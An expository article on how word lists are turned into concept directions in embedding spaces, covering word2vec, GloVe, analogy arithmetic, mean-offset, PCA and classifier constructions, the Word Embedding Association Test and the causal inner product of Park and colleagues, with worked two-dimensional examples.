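# Representing concepts as directions in embedding spaces derived from word lists

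## Word embeddings and directions in them

A word embedding maps every word in a vocabulary to a list of numbers, called a vector. A program learns these numbers from a large collection of text (a corpus). Each vector is a point in a space that usually has a few hundred dimensions, and words that occur in similar contexts get nearby points. The underlying assumption, called the distributional hypothesis, is that words used in similar ways have similar meanings. It comes from the linguistics of the 1950s.

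Researchers use directions in an embedding space as well as distances between words. The direction from "man" to "woman" is often roughly the same as the direction from "king" to "queen", so it can serve as a gender scale on which a word such as "nurse" has a position. Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, describes this as a predominant method among social scientists who work with embeddings. They have used it to track gender stereotypes across two centuries of books and the meanings of social class across the twentieth century. These findings all depend on whether the scale measures the concept it is named after.

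### How text becomes vectors

Word2vec, the program that made embeddings popular, came out of Google in 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two forms of it. The first hides a word and predicts it from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and it worked best with four neighbours on either side. The second, called skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. The vectors start as random numbers, and after a wrong prediction the program shifts them slightly to make the right answer more likely. The program is given no definitions, but over many corrections, words that fit the same gaps end up with similar vectors. Training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day, whereas an older kind of neural network had taken about eight weeks on one processor to train on 320 million.

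Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) reached a similar result in *GloVe* with a different method. Their program, also called GloVe, fits vectors to a table of how often each word occurs near every other word.

Both programs are now historical examples, and both give each word one vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, instead computes a new vector at each of its layers every time a word occurs. These vectors are called contextual embeddings. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much they differ from fixed vectors in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In every layer, a single fixed vector per word explained on average less than 5% of the variation among that word's contextual embeddings.

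Research has since moved to much larger models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude from this research that a claim about directions is well defined only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset. Partly for that reason, researchers still use embeddings with one vector per word for measurement. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) uses GloVe because its space is fixed and open to inspection, whereas a language model's vectors change from layer to layer and mix meaning with grammar and spelling.

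### Inner product, cosine, offset, direction and projection

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. This example uses invented vectors for six words: man (4, 3), woman (3, 4), king (12, 5), queen (6, 5), nurse (1, 3) and carpenter (4, 1).

The *inner product* of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For man and woman it is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. It depends on the vectors' lengths as well as on how closely their directions agree. The *cosine* removes the effect of length by dividing the inner product by both lengths. Man and woman each have length 5 (the square root of 16 + 9), so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Researchers usually call the word with the highest cosine the "nearest" word.

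An *offset* is the difference between the vectors of two words, such as woman − man = (3 − 4, 4 − 3) = (−1, 1). A *direction* is a vector whose length is ignored, so (−1, 1) and (−5, 5) give the same direction. By convention it is written with length 1, here about (−0.71, 0.71). The *projection* of a word is its inner product with that unit vector, which gives the word's position along the direction. The projection of nurse is −0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 3, or about 1.41, and that of carpenter is about −2.12, so nurse lies further toward the "woman" end.

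| Word | Vector | Projection | Projection after scaling the word to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 3) | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| woman | (3, 4) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| queen | (6, 5) | −0.71 | −0.09 |
| man | (4, 3) | −0.71 | −0.14 |
| carpenter | (4, 1) | −2.12 | −0.51 |
| king | (12, 5) | −4.95 | −0.38 |

The last column is the cosine between the word and the direction. King is the most "male" word by raw projection, mainly because its vector is long, but carpenter is the most "male" by cosine, which ignores length. Queen falls below zero in both columns, so zero does not separate the two poles, and a projection is better for comparing words than for classifying a single word. Researchers seldom rely on a single pair such as woman and man, and instead combine many example words into one direction using one of several formulas.

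### From rating scales to word analogies

The idea that a word's meaning is a position between opposites predates any program that could learn it from text. In the 1950s the psychologists Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum, at the University of Illinois, developed the semantic differential, in which a person rates a concept, such as FATHER, on seven-step scales between opposed adjectives like happy and sad, hard and soft, or slow and fast. Each scale runs from "extremely" through "quite" and "slightly" to a neutral midpoint, then through the same labels in reverse order to "extremely" at the other end.

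Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, postulated a space for these ratings in which each scale is a straight line through the origin and each concept is a point. A concept's rating on a scale is the projection of its point onto that line. The distance between two points represents the difference in meaning between the concepts, and a point's distance from the origin represents how intense the concept's meaning is.

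Many of the lines used by Osgood's group coincided. In an earlier study of social stereotypes, by Stagner and Osgood, the scales fair–unfair, kind–cruel, valuable–worthless, high–low and Christian–anti-Christian all correlated at about .90 or better. People were making the same good-or-bad judgement on each scale. Osgood's group therefore looked for the smallest set of independent directions, and the classic result was evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive).

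Osgood's axes had names from the start, and people supplied the coordinates. *Integrating Approaches to Word Representation* (Pinter, 2021) describes the decisive change as the realisation that individual dimensions need not mean anything. Once the dimensions had no labels, a program could fill in the coordinates for a whole vocabulary. But anyone who wanted a scale of strength or goodness now had to find it again as a direction across the unlabelled dimensions.

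*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that each relation between words has its own characteristic offset between word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen", and the same arithmetic correctly answered almost 40% of the paper's questions about grammatical forms. The word2vec paper by Mikolov and colleagues followed with 19,544 analogy questions, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", and counted only the exact word as correct. In its comparison, skip-gram vectors gave correct answers to 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. GloVe reached 75% overall a year later.

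Pennington and colleagues also had an explanation of why a difference between two vectors should carry meaning at all. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was only 0.085 times as probable. "Water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, had ratios close to 1. They built GloVe so that, up to a constant, the offset reproduces the logarithm of this ratio for any context word *k*:

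(ice − steam) · *k* ≈ log [ P(*k* near ice) / P(*k* near steam) ]

The vector for *k* comes from a second set, which the program learns for words as context. The logarithm is about 2.2 for "solid", −2.5 for "gas", 0.3 for "water" and almost 0 for "fashion". This kind of offset orders words by which of two other words they appear with more often. The order describes word use, and whether it also describes ice and steam themselves depends on how people write about them.

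Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that the analogy scores support the idea that relations are directions less strongly than they seemed to. The test computes king − man + woman and picks the nearest word after excluding the three question words. With the invented vectors above, the sum is (11, 6), and the nearest word is king, with a cosine of 0.995, followed by man (0.990) and queen (0.981). Excluding the question words makes queen the answer, even though the offset from king to queen, (−6, 0), is at 45 degrees to the offset from man to woman.

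Real vectors behaved similarly. When Linzen allowed the question words as answers, the nearest word was the starting word (king, in this example) in 93% of cases and the other added word (woman) in 5%. The experimenter's rule excluding these words is not evidence about the shape of the space, even though a person would exclude them too.

Linzen then tested how well the method worked without the offset, by returning the word closest to the starting word. For plurals this was right 70% of the time, because "bananas" lies next to "banana", and even moving in the opposite direction to the offset was right 45% of the time. Over all categories the nearest neighbour alone scored about .24, against .60 for the full method, so a good part of the success comes from the offset. Reversing the questions, which should make no difference if a relation is one fixed offset, cut accuracy from .90 to .53 for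 common capitals and from .69 to .17 for American cities and their states, although a state has many cities, so the reverse question there has no single answer.

Later work has made this criticism more specific. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) attributes the failures to the offsets, which are not similar enough to each other for the arithmetic to work as claimed. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy drops as the words in a question lie further apart. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe's accuracy fell from 75% to below 30% on a larger and better balanced set of analogies.

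Word vectors can encode a concept even when an analogy based on it fails. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, point out that vectors can carry a property even if the differences between word pairs are not parallel. There is no particular reason why the vector difference between a wooden thing and a plastic one should be the same for every pair. A direction can work as a scale even where analogy arithmetic such as king − man + woman fails.

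### Three claims that "the concept is a direction" can make

When someone calls gender or danger "a direction", they may mean that words can be ordered along it, that a model uses it, or that it matches the meaning of the concept's name. Discussions of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions, often conflate these claims. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it is a family of hypotheses. An offset added to a vector and a set of weights used to read a property from it are different mathematical objects, even if a computer stores both as the same kind of list, and evidence for one need not support the other.

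The easiest claim to check is that a direction orders words by a concept. One projects the words onto the direction and compares their order with an outside ranking, usually ratings by people. Plisiecki fitted directions in GloVe to ratings of up to 13,915 English words for pleasantness, excitement and control, the modern counterparts of Osgood's three dimensions. The words' positions along these directions correlated with the ratings at .73, .58 and .67, respectively. Because these correlations were measured on the same words used to fit the directions, they show that the ordering exists in the space, but not how well a direction built from a handful of examples would recover it.

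The claim that a model uses a direction is causal, and agreement with ratings cannot establish it. A researcher may be able to read a property from a model's vectors even if that property has no effect on the model's output. Testing the claim requires moving the model's internal vector along the direction and checking whether its output changes accordingly. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known case from 2024, in which researchers strengthened a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge. The claim applies to word2vec or GloVe only when another program takes their vectors as input, since the embedding itself is a fixed table of numbers.

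It is harder to establish what a direction means than whether it orders words well or whether a model relies on it. Both may be true of a direction that represents something merely correlated with the concept. Sommerauer and Fokkens faced this problem when they studied the property of having wheels. Their first set of words without wheels consisted largely of foods, animals and plants, so a classifier could have succeeded by separating vehicles from everything else. They had to add words that resemble the positive examples but lack the property, and used "sledge" and "ship" as starting points for finding them. Plisiecki's control direction raises a similar doubt. Across 27 emotions, positions on it correlated at .96 with positions on the pleasantness direction, which leaves little that is specific to control.

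Researchers can also miss a good direction by giving the concept the wrong name. Lee and colleagues describe a small network that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Researchers who looked for a linear distinction between black and white pieces in its internal vectors got only 62 to 75% of the squares right. When they looked for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

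How much evidence is needed to claim that a direction captures a concept's meaning depends partly on what one takes meaning to be. Arseniev-Koehler distinguishes two readings of the distributional hypothesis. On the strong reading, the pattern of a word's use *is* its meaning, so a direction that reproduces the pattern faithfully leaves little room for error. On the weak reading, use only correlates with meaning, and every direction needs a separate check that the correlation holds for its concept. Anyone who compares projections with human ratings has in practice adopted the weak reading, because the comparison makes sense only if something outside the text can show that the direction is wrong.

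## How a word list becomes a direction

Researchers commonly use one of six short calculations to turn the vectors of the words in a list into a direction. The calculations need different kinds of list, and each relies on an assumption about the list that researchers cannot check from the calculation itself. In the table, *a* and *b* are the vectors of words from the two poles, *n* and *m* are the numbers of words or pairs, and Σ is a sum over the list.

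| Construction | Direction | Input | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single offset | a − b | one pair | the two words differ only in the concept |
| Mean of paired offsets | (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) | n pairs | other differences cancel across the pairs |
| Difference of pole means | (1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/m) Σ bⱼ | two poles, of any sizes | the poles differ on average only in the concept |
| First principal component of offsets | the unit vector v with the largest Σ [v · (aᵢ − bᵢ)]² | n pairs | the concept is the largest component of the offsets |
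| Mean of a one-sided list | (1/n) Σ aᵢ | one pole | the concept is the main thing the words share |
| Normal of a linear classifier | w, where w · x + c is positive for members and negative for non-members | labelled members and non-members | a flat boundary separates the two groups because of the concept |

### One pair, many pairs and two poles

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) began with a single offset, she − he, in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. The occupations furthest toward "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest toward "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". They preferred this pair to "woman" and "man" because both pronouns are frequent and "man" has other senses, such as humankind.

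The subtraction also removes a large component unrelated to gender. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) explains that this component is present in almost all word vectors and that subtracting an antonym cancels it. The words then projected onto the direction still contain the component, which can shift all their positions by the same amount. This is one reason why zero may fail to separate the poles, as it did for "queen" in the earlier example. On the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, "male" and "female" both fall on the female side, with "female" further out.

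A single offset contains every difference between its two words. "Grandfather" differs from "grandmother" in gender, but it is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Averaging the offsets of several pairs reduces the effect of unrelated differences like this one, because they point in different directions and partly cancel. It doesn't remove an unrelated difference that most of the pairs share. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) averages the offsets of ten antonym pairs for each of 32 scales, such as good–bad.

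An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, instead averaged the words at each pole and subtracted one average from the other. A word's score is the cosine between its vector and the resulting axis. The poles need not be the same size, and nobody has to decide which word is the opposite of which. When they are the same size, the result is identical to the mean of paired offsets:

(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/n) Σ bᵢ

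The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the words are paired, so every pairing of the same words gives the same direction. Take a₁ = (2, 1), b₁ = (0, 1), a₂ = (2, 3) and b₂ = (0, 3). Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives two offsets of (2, 0), so their mean is (2, 0). Swapping the partners gives (2, −2) and (2, 2), whose mean is also (2, 0).

The pairing does affect how well the mean describes the individual pairs. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) proved that the mean offset is the single vector that moves each *b* to its partner *a* with the smallest average squared error. In the example, that error is 0 for the original pairs and 4 for the swapped ones, a difference that is lost if a researcher reports only the mean.

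Pairing can also affect the direction if the offsets are first scaled to the same length. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) did this for 28 scales in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, again with ten antonym pairs each. Scaling stops a pair of distant words from counting more than a pair of close ones. In the four-word example, scaling changes only the length of the mean, because the swapped offsets are equally long. If a₂ moves to (4, 3), the original pairs still give a horizontal direction, but the swapped pairs give (0.80, −0.13), tilted by about 9 degrees. Without scaling, both pairings would give (3, 0).

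### Principal components, where the pairing always counts

Bolukbasi and colleagues then combined the offsets of ten gender pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John, using principal component analysis (PCA). This method finds the line through the origin that lies closest to all the offsets, called the first component. The first component accounted for most of the offsets' total squared length, a far larger share than for ten random vectors of the same dimension, and they took it as the gender direction.

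With the original pairs from the example, both offsets are (2, 0), so the first component is horizontal and captures 100% of their squared length. Swapping the partners changes the offsets to (2, −2) and (2, 2), which have a total squared length of 16. The horizontal and vertical axes each capture 8 of this, as does every other line through the origin, so the share falls to 50% and there is no unique first component. The mean offset is (2, 0) in both cases. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) found a similar effect with real lists in *Bad Seeds*, where shuffling the pairs produced a less coherent direction.

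The calculation squares each projection, so it also ignores which way an offset points. Reversing one pair by mistake would change the mean but not the principal component. For the same reason, someone has to choose which end of the component is positive. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) does this by majority rule over labelled examples.

Papers that apply PCA to offsets don't all compute the same thing. Standard PCA first centres the data by subtracting the mean. Centring the offsets removes the vector that the other constructions use as the direction. In the example, the original offsets both become (0, 0), so there is no component to find. Im and Li point out that this happens whenever all offsets are equal, which is the ideal case for a direction. The swapped offsets become (0, −2) and (0, 2), and their first component is vertical, at right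 angles to the difference between the poles.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by subtracting the midpoint of each pair from both of its words. That leaves half the offset and its negative, whose squares add up to the uncentred result. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each offset by +1 or −1 at random before the analysis. The mean of the flipped offsets is close to zero in a large sample, so centring does little harm.

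Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, gives the general relation between the two methods. Uncentred PCA takes the leading eigenvector of cov(d) + μμᵀ, where μ is the mean of the offsets d and cov(d) is their covariance. If μ is large compared with the variation around it, this eigenvector and the mean point the same way. Henry compared the two directions on matched sentences for 17 concepts in six language models. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The mean's AUC was only 0.007 higher on average, though the gap was larger where the directions diverged. So for well-matched pairs the choice rarely matters, as long as the offsets are not centred.

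### One-sided lists and classifiers

When a word list has only one pole, there is no opposite pole to subtract, so the simplest direction is the mean of its word vectors. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, describe the main weakness of this method. Opposites occur in similar contexts, so the mean of "poor" and "impoverished" is likely to be close to "wealth" and "rich" as well. A word near this mean may therefore relate to money in general rather than to poverty in particular.

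It helps to subtract the mean of a background set from the mean of the word list. Wartena (2022), in *On the Geometry of Concreteness*, averaged the embeddings of 6,345 nouns that people had rated as concrete and subtracted the average of all 18,307 nouns in the data. Doing the same with 5,713 abstract nouns gave a direction almost exactly opposite to the first, with a cosine of −0.945. Wartena called this perhaps the most remarkable result of the study, since the two lists had no words in common, but part of it follows from the arithmetic. Deviations from an overall average must cancel when weighted by group size, so the concrete and abstract directions have to be nearly opposite unless the remaining 6,249 nouns shift the average to one side.

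*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) applies the same idea to 23 emotions in a language model. It averages the model's internal vectors over 125 short stories for each emotion, then subtracts the mean over all 23 emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being about an emotion. The choice of what to subtract therefore determines what each emotion is contrasted with, as the choice of second pole does in an antonym list.

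A linear classifier makes that contrast explicit by learning from both members and non-members. It adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *c* until w · x + c has the right sign for as many examples as possible. The boundary between the groups is a flat surface, and *w* is its normal, the direction at right angles to it. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) uses two such classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. The second has an explicit formula, which shows how the normal differs from the difference of pole means:

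w = S⁻¹ (mean of members − mean of non-members)

Here S is the covariance matrix that the two groups are assumed to share. It gives how much each coordinate varies within a group and how the coordinates vary together. If the difference of means is (2, 0), as in the four-word example, and within each group both coordinates have variance 2 and covariance 1, then *w* points along (2, −1), about 27 degrees from the difference of means. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, but it gets a negative weight because it helps to predict the part of the first coordinate that is unrelated to group membership.

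*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows two terms from neuroimaging for this difference. The classifier's normal is a "filter", the direction that makes the concept easiest to read. The difference of means is a "pattern", the direction in which the vectors move when the concept changes. In Henry's experiments, logistic regression detected concepts better, with a mean AUC of 0.998 on held-out sentences against 0.965 for the difference of means. The gain was only 0.002 in 54 of the 102 combinations of concept and model, but 0.119 in the 22 hardest. For concepts such as causation and authorisation, the difference of means missed much of the information that the vectors contained.

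Henry had 400 training sentences for each comparison, whereas a typical word list has perhaps twenty words. In a space of 300 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate twenty words into two groups, even if the groups are chosen at random. Perfect accuracy on the list is therefore no evidence that the direction represents the concept. Because many boundaries fit, the direction also depends heavily on the training method. Averaging the word vectors gives only one direction for a given list, which is a good reason to prefer it for short lists.

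### The Word Embedding Association Test

One of the best-known methods for measuring bias in embeddings computes no direction explicitly. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories, such as flowers with pleasant words. The embedding version uses cosines in place of reaction times. For a word *w* and two lists of attribute words, A and B, its score is

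s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Cosines are inner products of unit vectors. Writing û for the scaled version of a vector u, and using the fact that the inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products, one gets

s(w, A, B) = ŵ · (mean of â over A − mean of b̂ over B)

The expression in brackets, *d*, is the difference between the pole means, computed from unit vectors. The score equals the length of *d* times the cosine between *w* and *d*, so it ranks words exactly as their cosines with *d* would. For the invented vectors nurse (1, 3), woman (3, 4) and man (4, 3), the score is 0.9487 − 0.8222 = 0.1265, and *d* is (−0.2, 0.2), with length 0.2828. Dividing the score by the length of *d* gives 0.447, which is nurse's cosine with the offset woman − man. SemAxis would give the same ranking if An and colleagues had scaled the pole words' vectors to length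 1 before averaging them.

The complete test compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects. Its effect size is the difference between the two sets' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over both sets. The length of *d* cancels, so the effect size depends only on the direction and the target words. To get a p-value, Caliskan and colleagues counted how often a random split of the target words into two equal sets gives a larger difference than the original split. For flowers and insects against pleasant and unpleasant words, the effect size was 1.50 out of a maximum of 2. The study of human reaction times had found 1.35, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the subjects of the embedding test are words, not people.

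Caliskan and colleagues also used a variant that divides each word's score by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the attribute words. This divisor varies by word, so the score is no longer a projection, and two words at the same position along *d* can get different scores. With this variant, the association of 50 occupation names with female words correlated at .90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015.

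### What the choice of inner product changes

Every construction ends with an inner product between a word's vector and a direction, and the ordinary inner product weights all coordinates equally. A more general form is xᵀMy, where the matrix M sets how much each coordinate and each pair of coordinates contributes. Changing M changes which directions count as perpendicular, and so which concepts count as unrelated.

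In the classifier example, the word vector (0, 3) has an ordinary inner product of 0 with the difference of means, (2, 0). If M is S⁻¹, the inner product becomes −2, because the calculation amounts to projecting the word vector onto the classifier's normal. Linear discriminant analysis and the difference of means therefore use the same direction and differ only in which inner product they take with it.

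A common choice for M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the whole vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening, which transforms the word vectors so that they have the same spread in every direction. Some researchers use it to separate concepts, as in the causal inner product for language models. But people may also associate concepts such as softness and kindness with each other. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the word vectors of several language models, the correlation between projections and human ratings fell by about 20% on average. Whitening may still suit a researcher who wants to change one property of a model without affecting others, but here it removed information that was useful for measuring what people associate with a word.

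Whether to use cosines or raw projections is a separate choice. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled all word vectors to length 1 at the start, which removes the difference between the two. In Wartena's data, cosines agreed better with ratings of concreteness than raw projections did.

### Where word lists come from

The formulas start with a word list that someone has already chosen. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias and looked for the origin of each. Many of the papers used more than one source.

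| Source | Papers (of 18) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus under study | 7 | frequent identity terms from Wikipedia |
| Earlier papers on bias | 7 | lists from Bolukbasi and colleagues or Caliskan and colleagues |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | words from the Implicit Association Test |
| The researchers' own selection | 5 | terms for demographic groups |
| Dictionaries and lexical databases | 3 | sentiment lexicons, ConceptNet |
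| Crowd workers | 2 | ratings of items by gender, race and class |
| Population statistics | 2 | names from the US census |

Lists from psychology have a record of use, but psychologists chose them for experiments on people. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the association-test paper, reprints the lists in full. The pleasant words include "diploma" and "vacation", and the unpleasant ones "divorce", "jail" and "poverty", so the scale from pleasant to unpleasant is also related to social class. The researchers used only existing lists, which protected them from the suspicion of choosing words to fit the result. But they had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the corpus, and they deleted the same number of European American names at random to keep the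 sets balanced.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their pairs on words suggested by crowd workers. The workers listed words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and the test used the 50 most frequent for each gender. When each word was assigned the gender of whichever word in the pair was closer, herself–himself gave the correct answer for 93% of the words and Mary–John for 75%.

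An and colleagues produced word lists in bulk for SemAxis. They started from the antonyms in ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts, and removed phrases and non-English words. Where two pairs differed only by a synonym, such as empower–prohibit and empower–forbid, they kept one. Crowd workers then judged whether the words in each pair had opposite meanings, which eliminated entries like "5" and "3" or "have" and "has". Next, the researchers removed pairs whose directions were too similar to another pair's (a cosine above 0.4). Purposely–accidentally and advisedly–accidentally, for example, had a cosine of 0.51. After they dropped words missing from the Google News embedding, 732 pairs remained.

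The average absolute cosine between two of these 732 axes is 0.062, compared with about 0.05 for random directions in 300 dimensions, so most of the axes are close to independent. This doesn't show that each axis measures what its two words name. When An and colleagues built a positive–negative axis from each of 100 word pairs, the AUC for classifying other words ranged from 0.67 for happy–evil to 0.92 for good–bad.

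Averaging each pole word with its ten nearest neighbours, to make an axis less dependent on one pair, raised the mean AUC from 0.78 to 0.81 and the worst result from 0.67 to 0.71. The gain may be modest because a word's neighbours often include its opposite, which pulls the two poles together.

### Constructions in use in 2025 and 2026

All six constructions are still used, now mostly on vectors from language models. Averages are the most common choice. Besides the two studies by Kozlowski and Boutyline, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) builds its cultural axes from the mean of antonym offsets. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from a model's internal vectors, describes the difference of means as a common approach and tests it alongside PCA and linear classifiers. Stoltz documents the *get_direction* function in text2map, an R package that social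 scientists use for text analysis. The function offers both kinds of average as well as PCA, and uses the mean of paired offsets by default.

The other constructions serve narrower purposes. The study of vision-language models and shape uses one antonym offset per scale. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) applies PCA to the offsets between antonyms in the same word cluster. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares classifier normals with class means.

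Some of the evidence for using averages comes from steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal vectors, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. Im and Li tested this on a Llama chat model from 2023 with questions about seven kinds of behaviour. With the mean offset, the model gave the intended answer to 90% of the questions about refusing requests, compared with 80% for a classifier's normal and 64% for the first principal component of the offsets. The mean was also the most accurate for the other six behaviours. Im and Li plotted the vectors for one of those six and found that the examples varied mostly at right angles to the difference between positive and negative answers, as in the centred version of the four-word example. Henry later compared the mean with uncentred components and found almost no difference, but that comparison measured how well a direction separates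 sentences, not how well it steers a model.

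## Word pairs that differ in one respect, and directions in language models

The best direction for separating sentences may not be the best one for steering a model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the two kinds of direction are related. They defined a concept as any factor that one can change in isolation. The language of a word is a concept in this sense, because one can translate "king" as "roi" without changing its meaning.

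### Concepts as counterfactual pairs

In this definition, a concept is a variable *W* with two values, 0 and 1. The text so far influences *W*, and *W* influences *Y*, the next word that a language model produces. *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) are the words the model would produce if *W* were set to 0 or 1 with nothing else changed. For the concept male⇒female, these counterfactual pairs include (man, woman) and (king, queen), and the full set of pairs specifies the concept. The arrow points to the value that counts as 1, which gives the direction a sign.

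Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values gives a well-defined word. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once. Verb tense and the plural of nouns are not separable either, because they apply to different kinds of word.

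A language model computes a context vector λ(x) from the text x and has a fixed vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. Park and colleagues call the space containing λ(x) the embedding space and the space containing γ(y) the unembedding space. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so words whose vectors have a larger inner product with the context vector are more likely.

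A concept *W* has a direction g(W) in the unembedding space if the offset γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of g(W) for every counterfactual pair. This turns the older observation that woman − man is roughly parallel to queen − king into an exact condition.

### Reading a concept and changing it

The measurement theorem connects g(W) to the model's probabilities. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are

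log [ P(queen) / P(king) ] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α (λ · g(W))

The first step follows from the formula for the probabilities, whose normalising constant cancels in the ratio. The second step assumes that the offset is a multiple of g(W), and α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The same direction therefore predicts the choice between "roi" and "reine", with a different α. The assumption that the offsets are parallel still has to be tested.

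A classifier trained on text can also find a direction that predicts gender, but it may rely on other properties that correlate with gender. If the French texts were mostly about men, it could learn to treat French as a sign that a text is about a man. A direction from counterfactual pairs avoids this as long as the pairs differ only in gender.

The intervention theorem concerns a direction h(W) in the embedding space, which one adds to the context vector to change the output. Park and colleagues define it through pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two contexts must give different probabilities for *W* but the same probabilities for every concept *Z* that is causally separable from it. If the directions exist, they satisfy

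h(W) · g(W) > 0 and h(W) · g(Z) = 0

Adding a multiple of h(W) to the context vector raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but leaves the probability of "roi" relative to "king" unchanged. The theorem doesn't guarantee that "queen" becomes the most likely word overall, and it applies only to separable concepts.

An invented example in two dimensions shows why g(W) and h(W) can differ. The output-word vectors are king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). The gender offset is (1, 0) in both languages, and the language offset is (1, 1) for both genders. With the context vector (0, 0), all four words are equally likely. Adding twice the gender offset, (2, 0), raises the probability of "queen" over "king" from 50% to 88%, but it also raises "roi" over "king" to 88%. The gender offset is the right direction for reading gender in this example, but adding it changes language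 as well. Adding (2, −2) instead changes only gender, giving "queen" 88% over "king" and leaving "roi" at 50%.

### The causal inner product

Training does not determine whether two directions are perpendicular. Multiplying every output-word vector by an invertible matrix, and every context vector by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves all the probabilities the same but can change the angles between word vectors. There is therefore no obvious reason to prefer the ordinary inner product for comparing concepts.

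Park and colleagues defined a causal inner product, which makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. In the general form xᵀMy, this requires g(W)ᵀ M g(Z) = 0 for every separable pair W and Z. They proved that if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, then h(W) = M g(W), so the directions for reading and for changing a concept can each be computed from the other.

To find M without listing thousands of concepts, they assumed that separable concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly drawn word is French should not help predict its gender. This assumption narrows M down to a family of matrices. They had no principle for choosing one and used the simplest, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output-word vectors, which is the whitening described earlier. In the four-word example, this matrix turns the gender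 offset (1, 0) into (4, −4), the direction that changed gender without changing language.

Independence is plausible for gender and language, but less so for concepts that people associate with each other, such as softness and kindness.

### The experiment on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from 2023. They used 27 concepts, most of them from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, and had GPT-4 write the pairs for eight others.

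| Kind of concept | Concepts | Example pair | Pairs per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical forms | 10 | accept, accepted | 4–63 |
| Words derived from other words | 6 | agree, agreement | 5–18 |
| Translation | 4 | April, avril | 22–46 |
| Capital letters | 1 | always, Always | 34 |
| Common and rare synonyms | 1 | bad, terrible | 32 |
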